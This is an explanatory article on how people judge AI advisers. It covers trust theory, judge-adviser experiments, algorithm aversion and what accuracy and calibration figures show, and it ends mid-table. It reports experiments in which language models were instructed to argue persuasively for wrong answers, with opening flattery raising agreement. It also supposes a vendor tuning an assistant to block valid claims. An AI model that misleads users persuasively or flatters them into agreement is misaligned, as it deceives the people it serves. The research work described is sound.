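# Trust in AI colleagues: checking accuracy, reliability, explanations, change over time and incentives

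## What does it mean to trust an adviser, and which properties can be checked?

An adviser is any person or system whose recommendation or work someone else must decide whether to accept. Doctors, accountants and colleagues are advisers, and AI systems that draft contracts or screen expense claims increasingly are too. People ask advisers for help because they cannot easily work out the answer themselves, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the answer they get is good. Organisational psychologists, engineers who study automation and philosophers have worked on this problem mostly separately, and they use the word "trust" in slightly different ways.

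Five properties of an adviser affect how much to rely on it. *Accuracy* is the share of its outputs that are correct on a stated set of tasks. *Reliability* is how consistently it performs across repeated runs, reworded requests and varied conditions. *Explainability* is how well a person can understand and check an explanation of its output. *Observability under drift* is how well an outsider can tell that its behaviour, or the mix of cases it meets, has changed since its last test. *Incentive alignment* is how far the incentives that shape its behaviour reward it for serving the person it advises.

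### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Each month, a payroll officer uses an AI assistant to mark the overtime claims that break the rules, and she signs the list before wages go out. If the list is wrong, colleagues lose pay and she answers for it. Her *trust* is her willingness to accept that vulnerability because she expects the assistant to do the work well. Her *reliance* is the act of signing. The assistant's *trustworthiness* consists of the properties that would make her trust warranted.

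The three can easily occur separately. If she has no time to check a list on the last working day, she may sign it even though she does not trust it. In another month she may trust the list completely and still recompute every claim by hand because the auditors insist. In either month, the assistant could be good or bad at the work.

The definition of trust here comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which adds that the willingness must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The paper separates being willing to take a risk from taking it. In its model, a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives, and acts only if the trust is greater. The same officer with the same trust might therefore approve a £20 deduction without checking it, but not one of £5,000. The paper also distinguishes trust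 from predictability. Its example is a boss who punishes whoever brings him bad news. His staff can predict what he will do, and for that reason they tell him nothing. An assistant that misreads the night-shift rule in the same way every month is predictable in this sense.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use automated equipment, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, shortage of time and the operator's confidence in her own skill can all interrupt this process. According to both papers, a person's trust can't be inferred from her behaviour, which matters more here than whether trust is an attitude or a willingness.

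*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give examples of each from older technology. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

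*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who take advice from AI, point out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but is only complying. If the payroll assistant is right about 95 claims in 100 and the officer signs all 100, she gets 95 right without showing that she can find the other five.

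The officer needs her trust to vary with the assistant's real capability, and Lee and See distinguish three properties of such trust. *Calibration* is the match between levels of trust and capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes one level of capability from another; when resolution is poor, a large fall in capability barely changes the user's trust. *Specificity* can be functional, as when the officer trusts the assistant on ordinary weekday shifts but not on shifts that cross midnight, or temporal, as when her trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

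The officer is also a *human in the loop*, a person who must review, approve or be able to stop an AI system's output before or while it takes effect. Some laws require such a person, but she may still be unable to tell a good list from a bad one.

### Three lists of what to look for

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on trust at work, some of which proposed as many as ten characteristics of a trustworthy person, and reduced them to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer, so we always need to specify what we trust someone to do. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes that the other person wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is the truster's perception that the other person keeps to principles the truster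 finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost is following a principle, but lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate the three qualities with a would-be mentor. A highly able mentor with a spotless reputation may have no particular attachment to the junior colleague, who would then be unwise to admit mistakes to her. A devoted mentor who does not understand the company's politics may do real damage. A shortage of any one quality can undermine trust, but they leave open how low each can fall before trust is lost.

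Lee and See adapted this for machines. *Performance* is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability and its competence at the operator's task. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why someone built it, and whether the operator is using it as the designer intended. They pair performance with ability, process with integrity and purpose with benevolence. They also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based on understanding motives survives better than trust based only on reliable performance.

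The pairing of purpose with benevolence is weaker than the others. Benevolence concerns the person who trusts, whereas purpose, as Lee and See define it, concerns the designer's intent. They connect purpose with a positive orientation towards the user, but a system can do what its designer intended without benefiting the user. Suppose the payroll assistant's vendor earns a share of every claim the assistant blocks. An assistant that blocks too many claims then works as intended, while staff lose money.

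People also seem to grant the three properties to humans and machines in different orders. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start of a working relationship, because reputation and third parties can supply evidence of it, and benevolence to matter more as experience accumulates. *Position Paper* (Pollick, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a short review of trust between people and AI systems, describes the reverse for automation. People start with something like faith in the machine's good intent, lose that faith when it makes errors, and then judge it by its ability. If so, users of AI start by trusting its good intent, the property for which they have the least evidence.

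The third list comes from philosophy and starts from a harder case. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other, when she has no opinions of her own in the field that she could use to test them. He discusses five sources of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
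- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- track record

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to trust, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. She can still watch how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression through polish. This warning applies fairly strongly to language models, which write fluently whether or not the content is right.

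Agreement is treacherous for a different reason. Suppose that expert X endorses a hypothesis H, and then expert Y endorses it too. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the two endorsements. If each expert is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, and they judge independently, the two together multiply the odds by 16. If Y simply follows X, then Y is equally likely to agree whether H is true or false, the second fraction is 1, and the novice is left with the original 4. Goldman shows that Y need not copy slavishly for this to happen. It is enough that Y follows X no more often when X is right than when X is wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle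 about non-independent opinions is true in general, and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, the arithmetic is a useful caution for the payroll officer who puts a disputed claim to a second assistant. If both run on the same underlying model, they may share their mistakes, and the second "yes" may be worth very little.

A novice can often discover an adviser's interests more easily than the adviser's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may also prefer to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied. Even so, a reader who knew nothing about oncology could take the sponsor into account when judging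 a study's conclusions.

Goldman considers track record perhaps the best of the five. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to judge it later, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can become checkable by anyone. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees such predictions come true repeatedly can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the predictor knows something.

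The five properties map onto the three lists as follows.

| Property | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Goldman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ability, within a domain | Performance | Track record; credentials and agreement as indirect signs |
| Reliability | Mostly integrity, through consistency of past actions | Performance | Track record, if long enough to show variation |
| Explainability | No heading; openness counts towards integrity or benevolence | Process | Arguments given |
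| Observability under drift | No heading; the truster updates her perceptions after each outcome | No heading; temporal specificity is a quality of the user's trust | No heading |
| Incentive alignment | Benevolence | Purpose | Interests and biases |

None of the lists has a separate heading for change over time, though two of the papers discuss it. Mayer and colleagues say that good and bad outcomes feed back into the truster's view of the other's ability, benevolence and integrity, and that a mentor whose skills stay constant can become less able to help when top management changes its philosophy. Lee and See cover change under temporal specificity. Both discussions concern whether the truster catches up with a change, and neither paper includes whether the adviser makes its changes visible among the things to look for.

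The omission was probably reasonable, because human colleagues mostly change slowly and the people around them notice. Relying on a track record means assuming that the expert who earned it is the one now giving advice, which is rarely in doubt with humans. When a vendor replaces the model behind the payroll assistant, the name on the screen stays the same, but the record may no longer apply. Goldman allows novices to give some credit to people trained by a proven expert, but notes that some experts pass on their skill better than others. A model's record gives at most that kind of reason to trust its next version.

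From her desk, the officer can compare a cited overtime rule with the rulebook and submit the same claim twice in different words. Accuracy is harder to check because she learns about errors late and doesn't hear about all of them. An employee who loses valid overtime will complain, but one who is overpaid probably won't, so the adviser's record would look well established while leaving out most overpayments. She also depends on somebody telling her about the vendor's fee arrangement and the date of the last update.

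### Is it trust if you keep asking?

Philosophers disagree about whether checking an adviser is the opposite of trusting one, because they disagree about what trust adds to reliance.

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 essay that did much to make trust a topic in moral philosophy, argues that to trust people is to rely on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his good will towards them. Trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, exposes a person to betrayal. A customer who stops trusting a shop after a poisoning can still rely on it, because concern for profits gives the owner reason to take precautions.

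Baier writes that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. Her view leaves plenty of room for questions, but they have to be about motive, because habit or fear could also produce a clean record. She also analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, however kindly she meant it. So a user should ask where an adviser's discretion ends. If the payroll assistant can write to employees as well as mark their claims, the officer has entrusted it with that correspondence as well as the list of claims.

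The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on interest rather than on good will, as Baier did. On his account of trust as "encapsulated interest", I trust you when I think you have reason to count my interests among your own, typically because you want our relationship to continue. It is then useful to ask what the adviser stands to lose if the advice goes badly for me. A human colleague who must face the officer every morning obviously has something to lose. For an AI assistant, the company that sells it has to answer the question, and economists who study biased advice have worked out when such an answer should be believed.

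Both accounts make it hard to say that people can trust a machine at all. Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for its actions, so people can rely on it but cannot properly trust it. Talk of trustworthy AI then risks drawing attention away from the people who build and deploy the systems. Empirical researchers disagree about whether trust can extend to machines. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and say that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. Lee and See explicitly include automation among the agents a person can trust.

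Ryan's view would separate the payroll officer's questions about how well the software works from her questions about what its makers and her employer want from it. That division seems right whatever one thinks about the word "trust". Pollick and colleagues report research in which people see AI agents as having no goals of their own, and so as less self-interested and more impartial than humans. Someone can be right that the software has no goals of its own and still overlook how much its vendor wants from it.

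*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) defines trust in an AI system as the expectation that it will uphold a stated contract. The trust is warranted when it results from the system's actual ability to uphold that contract. Asking questions is then part of trusting, because people need to find out what the contract is. "The assistant catches at least 98 of every 100 invalid claims under this year's overtime agreement" can be tested because it specifies a task, a threshold and a set of rules, whereas "the assistant is accurate" is too vague to test. But a contract covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. This one, for example, does not limit how many valid claims the assistant may block.

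C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust leaves the least room for checking. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues that to trust something is to rely on it and no longer deliberate about whether it will prove reliable. People can trust objects in this sense as well as other people, and constant questioning is the opposite of trust. Nguyen has a point about the purpose of trust, because a payroll officer who re-examines every line of the assistant's work gains only a second opinion.

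But people can question something carefully before they take an unquestioning attitude towards it. A climber inspects her rope on the ground and then stops thinking about it on the rock face. On this reading of Nguyen's view, people should ask hard questions before settling into trust, and ask them again when there is reason to think that the thing they trust has changed. It is harder to know when to ask again with an AI adviser than with a rope, because anyone who looks can see wear on a rope, while the officer may have no sign that this month's assistant differs from last month's.

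Mayer and colleagues raise a related worry that where an organisation controls its staff tightly, people may credit the controls for good behaviour and not see it as evidence of trustworthiness. Checks also reduce the vulnerability that, on their definition, makes trust necessary. The officer's checks and her trust therefore serve partly the same purpose, and although this is no reason for her to check less, she has to rely on trust for whatever she cannot check.

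### How experiments measure reliance

Because people's behaviour doesn't always match their attitudes, researchers need to observe reliance directly. They usually do this with a *judge-adviser* experiment, in which a participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then answers again. The first answer shows what she would have said without help, so the change between the two answers measures the effect of the advice.

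For numerical questions, researchers commonly express that change as a weight:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If the officer first estimates that a department worked 40 hours of overtime, the assistant says 60, and she settles on 45, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight measures how far she moved toward the assistant's estimate, but not whether moving was wise.

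When answers are either right or wrong, the informative cases are those where the judge's first answer conflicts with the advice. A judge who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice is under-relying on the adviser, and one who gives up a right answer for wrong advice is over-relying. An experimenter who records only how often people end up agreeing with the AI can't distinguish these cases, or tell whether a participant followed the advice or had already reached the same answer.

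Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this step-by-step protocol. Four used a concurrent one, in which the participant sees the advice together with the question (some studies used both). The step-by-step protocol is the better measure, but it changes the behaviour being measured, because a person who has committed to an answer has already thought about the problem. The payroll officer normally sees the assistant's list first and may never form a view of her own. The participants also differ from her, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and only two used people with experience of the domain or of AI.

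## How do people decide whether to rely on an AI or a human adviser?

Before AI assistants became common, psychologists reached two conclusions that seem to conflict. One group reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms forecast better than humans. Another reported in 2019 that people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. More recent experiments, in which the adviser can argue for its advice, suggest that both groups were partly right.

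### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple statistical models usually forecast better than people do. A meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, published in 2000, found that algorithms did about 10% better on average. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines why many people still preferred human forecasters.

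In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw the application details of real students and forecast how each student had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same details. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they were, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and some had no practice. Ten paid forecasts followed, each earning $1 if it came within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. Before starting these, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

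People who had watched the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. The model was better in all five studies, so rejecting it tended to cost them money. Dietvorst and colleagues explain this with the example of a satnav. Drivers who pick a slow route themselves usually think little of it, but many would stop trusting a satnav that made the same mistake.

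Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held across tasks that included estimating a number from an image and forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

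Part of the conflict may come from whose judgement the model was compared with. In most of the 2015 studies, people chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and Logg and colleagues also found less appreciation of algorithms when people faced that choice. But in one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

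Control may matter too. The 2015 participants had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, whereas people who take advice can move their own estimate only part of the way towards it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) favour a third explanation, that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective. This is probably true in general, but it doesn't fit these two papers well, because people still preferred the algorithm for forecasting romantic attraction, which is very subjective.

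Experience of error is the most useful explanation for why people sometimes favour algorithms and sometimes avoid them. Dietvorst and colleagues expected that people might trust an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. If so, the same person could favour an algorithm at first and avoid it later. People also vary a lot. *In Praise of Computation*, an article with preliminary findings from a range of settings, reports that people split about equally when they choose between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not move.

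### Five conversations with an adviser

Unlike a forecasting model that gives a number, a language model can defend its answer, reply to objections and compliment the person who raised them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people can still learn how good such an adviser is. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

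Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by chat, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct.

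Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

| Adviser and participants | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback? | Switched: adviser always right so far | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong so far |
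|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, students | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5, students | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, students | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, students | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| GPT-5, adults online | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Another participant, adults online | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third and fourth rows come from a single experiment in which researchers randomly chose who received feedback. With feedback, 67% of people switched when the adviser had always been right and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The adviser's record therefore had no detectable effect on people who received no feedback, and there is no reason to think they preferred the bad adviser.

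The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation of this experiment. The researchers had picked for it the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Everyone who switched to the adviser's answer was therefore over-relying on it, and a perfect record made people about three times as likely to switch. Learning how accurate the adviser had been didn't help them see that it was wrong this time.

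Some people would change their answer after any conversation, because they were unsure to begin with. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at

$$\frac{1 - c}{2}$$

where *c* is the participant's confidence in her first answer. Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and someone who was certain never would. For the unsure students in the first row the chance rate was about 40%, so the 61% who followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four is well above it. The 21% in the third row is not significantly above its chance rate of about 3%, though with at most 61 people in each group the test could have missed a real effect.

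### Why people needed feedback

Jones and colleagues designed every set of four conversations so that a participant could not judge the adviser by counting how often it agreed with her. Each set covered four answers she felt sure of, two right and two wrong. An adviser that was always right would agree with her right answers and disagree with her wrong ones, and an adviser that was always wrong would do the reverse, so either would agree with her twice. She could tell which adviser she had only from the quality of its arguments or from the correct answers.

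People could partly tell from an adviser's arguments whether it was right. In the experiment with confident students, participants who got no feedback were tested over several conversations. In the early ones, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Although these participants resisted many of the false claims, they began the fifth conversation as ready to believe the adviser as people whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

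This may be more reasonable than it sounds. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so people had little reason to assume that a disagreement meant the adviser was wrong.

The result has limited reach because the researchers chose questions that people find hard. A payroll officer who knows the overtime agreement is right far more than 55% of the time when she feels sure, so she learns more about her assistant from each disagreement. Earlier experiments with human advisers, which Jones and colleagues cite, found that people could sometimes judge advice without feedback, partly by noticing whether the adviser confidently agreed with them. The researchers deliberately removed that clue from the new experiment. The finding therefore applies best when people ask about things they don't know, as most people do.

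The evidence is also narrow. Both experiments without feedback used psychology undergraduates at one American university and GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The experiment with older adults and GPT-5 gave everyone feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are weak evidence about months of daily use. Other experiments address how people learn about accuracy over a longer run of tasks with patchy feedback.

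### How a conversation can outweigh a bad record

Some participants in the same experiment did not talk to the adviser and saw only the line "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who talked to the adviser. The adviser's record affected switching in both formats. Among people who received feedback, 25% followed the one-line hint from an adviser that had always been right, and 6% followed it from one that had always been wrong.

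Jones and colleagues expected conversation to make people more sensitive to the adviser's record, but found no sign of this on their main measure. The results fit a simpler account in which two separate effects add up. People learn from feedback whether the adviser's choice is a good signal, and hearing the adviser's argument makes them more likely to follow that choice, whatever they have learned. People who are sure of their own answer can resist the argument once they know the adviser is bad, but those who are unsure have no firm answer to weigh against it, which is probably why so many of the unsure students followed an adviser that had already made four mistakes.

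The researchers also had another language model label the tactics in each conversation to find out what made arguments succeed. When the adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds that the participant finally agreed were about two and a half times as high. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than short ones. Arguing for the truth gave the adviser an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the participant was 90% confident, but only about one point when the participant was 50% confident.

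People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

### AI advisers and human advisers

In the last experiment, GPT-5 advised some participants and another participant advised the others. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human.

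Jones and colleagues varied the source of the advice, whereas Logg and colleagues had varied what people believed about the source. The experiment by Jones and colleagues mostly measured the difference between what GPT-5 writes and what a stranger writes, and did not test whether people now trust machines more than humans. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly, while about half of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI, and that belief made no detectable difference to whether the person persuaded them.

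The strangers were also weak competition. They had to argue for assigned answers, which contradicted their own answers about half the time, and many knew little about the subject. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. A colleague who had worked with the overtime rules for ten years would presumably do better against the payroll assistant.

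Past mistakes reduced the AI advisers' persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', much as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted. In the fifth conversation, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, while one that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Jones and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People may think language models are more deterministic than humans, and so treat their past behaviour as a better guide to what they will do next. Or the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers so badly that being right earned them little credit.

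But the AI started from a very high level of trust. It won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and a perfect record did not raise that figure significantly. Even after being wrong half the time, it persuaded about as many people as a human who had never been wrong. The 2015 participants gave up on a good forecaster too quickly, while many people in these experiments stayed with a bad adviser for too long. In both cases people trusted the machine at first and trusted it less after seeing its mistakes. How far their trust fell seems to have depended partly on how confident they were in their own answer and whether the machine could talk.

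### Mistaken or misleading?

After the first experiment, participants rated two explanations for the adviser's false statements on a seven-point scale. One was that it had made errors, and the other was that it had instructions to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, errors averaged 5.7 and instructions 5.9, so participants saw that it was unreliable but couldn't tell why. The instructions were the true explanation, since the model could answer the questions correctly without them.

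The study did not include an honestly mistaken adviser, so it can't show how people would have rated one. This uncertainty matters because honest mistakes and biased advice call for different precautions. If the payroll assistant is simply bad at night shifts, the officer can check the night shifts. But if its vendor has tuned it to block claims, its errors will fall wherever the vendor gains, and its most persuasive arguments may be for those errors. Experiments on sponsored advice test more directly whether people notice this kind of bias.

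### When there is no correct answer

People also ask AI systems questions that no feedback will ever settle, such as whether to take a promotion or go to a friend's party. They need another way to judge the adviser, and an obvious one is whether it thinks as they do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an adviser can think like the person it advises. It can recommend the decision that the person's values favour, or it can argue from those values, and it can do either without the other.

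In one study, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a standard questionnaire about values, and their scores were used to build three advisers for each person. For example, someone who ranks kindness above achievement might have to choose between going to her friend Maya's birthday party and preparing a presentation. One adviser told her to go because being there shows that she cares. Another also told her to go, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third told her to stay at home, saying that caring for Maya includes not overextending herself.

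Over eight such dilemmas, people most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option they did not favour. This adviser got 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the one that shared both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that shared only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative argued from values they accept. Shared values alone were not enough to attract people, because when two advisers both recommended the favoured option, participants showed no detectable preference for the one that argued from their values.

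A less interesting explanation is that the researchers misjudged which decision some people favoured, since they inferred it from the questionnaire and did not ask people what they would do. Someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home and prepare, in which case the adviser meant to disagree with her was agreeing with her.

The preference faded when Park and colleagues asked participants which of the same advisers they would use for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. No adviser was a consistent favourite, and participants refused all three more often as the adviser's role grew. Refusals made up 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on the person's behalf. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, which used the same six tasks, because the drafting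 tasks involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical, and participants hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

### The kind of task

Wheeler and colleagues covered a wider range of work in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant said how far they would trust an AI agent (a program that carries out the task itself), a human worker, and a human-AI team with each of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

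On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for the AI agent, 3.41 for the human worker and 3.43 for the two as a team. Adding an AI to a human therefore made almost no difference to trust. Trust in the AI agent alone was highest for learning and travel, at about 3.3, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at about 2.5. When Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of each task people would hand over, travel and communication ranked highest and mental health ranked lowest. Support at work was in the lower half.

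In this sample, 62% reported a positive attitude to AI and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the general public might well hand over less. The ranking of tasks is probably more reliable than the figures for how much people handed over. The ranking fits the older idea that people are less willing to rely on machines for tasks that seem personal or subjective. But the researchers did not choose tasks to test that idea, and they can't tell whether it or the higher stakes of a health decision explains the result.

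### What people say and what changes their choices

Survey results on trust in AI vary widely. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97% of American workers rely on human judgement before they turn to AI. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of non-managerial staff trust AI more than their own judgement. Both could be true, since someone can think about a problem first and still trust the AI's answer if it differs from their own.

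The first figure comes from a survey of about a thousand workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs. The second comes from an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American office workers by Charter, a workplace research and media company. All worked at firms with at least 100 employees and already used AI at work, and 503 were executives. Peck names no outside sponsor. She points out that the survey measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI advice on important decisions. SurveyMonkey (2026), in a poll with CNBC, says workers who use AI show "no signs of overreliance", but a questionnaire can't establish that because it doesn't show whether the advice they accepted was right.

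Surveys and experiments both suggest that people are warier of AI that acts on its own. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by the software company SAS, in which 66% said they trusted AI agents and about three-quarters said they trusted generative AI more broadly. Park and colleagues' participants likewise grew more reluctant as the adviser's role moved from talking to acting.

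Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' survey worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance, but privacy concern did not predict how much of a task they would hand over once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Trust in the agent was the best predictor, with each extra point of trust associated with about half a point more delegation on a five-point scale. People would also delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Because participants rated trust and delegation in the same questionnaire, some of the link between the two may only show that they answered consistently.

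Wheeler and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how an AI should do a task. In the answers, 17% mentioned accuracy, safety or reliability, but only 3% asked for sources, reasoning or proof that the work had been done, which would let people check it.

The two bodies of evidence differ most on whether people favor humans or AI. People in Wheeler and colleagues' survey said they trusted human workers more than AI agents, while people in Jones and colleagues' experiment adopted the AI's answers more often than a human's. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the survey presumably asked about competent workers, while the human in the experiment was a stranger with a script.

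Jones and colleagues found a gap between what people said they would do and what they did. Students who had watched their adviser get four answers wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, even though most of them had just followed it.

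## What do accuracy and reliability figures tell a user?

Someone who gets no feedback on an adviser's answers can look for a published accuracy figure instead. Suppose the vendor of the payroll assistant says the assistant judges 95% of overtime claims correctly. The figure is useful, but the officer still needs to know which claims the vendor tested, which ones the assistant got wrong and what each kind of error costs.

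### What an average leaves out

Accuracy depends on the tasks as well as on the adviser. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task each model can complete. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates from a revised set of tasks. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

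Mistakes in the test can also distort accuracy figures. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped those tasks, and measured accuracy rose for all the AI agents they tested.

An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the officer receives 1,000 claims, 900 for ordinary weekday shifts and 100 for shifts that cross midnight. The assistant could be right about 891 of the weekday claims and 59 of the night claims, making it 95% accurate overall but only 59% accurate on night claims. At a hospital where half the overtime claims are for shifts that cross midnight, the same assistant would be 79% accurate.

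Finally, some errors do more harm than others. If 50 claims in every 1,000 break the rules, an assistant that never flags a claim is 95% accurate even though it catches none of them. The officer therefore needs separate figures for the invalid claims the assistant misses, which cost her employer money, and the valid claims it blocks, which leave her colleagues unpaid.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

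An assistant that states its confidence in each answer can help the officer find its errors. Its confidence is well *calibrated* if it matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. In this invented example, two assistants each judge 1,000 claims and get 950 right.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right, assistant A | Right, assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 850 | 833 (98%) | 808 (95%) |
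| 80% | 135 | 108 (80%) | 128 (95%) |
| 60% | 15 | 9 (60%) | 14 (93%) |

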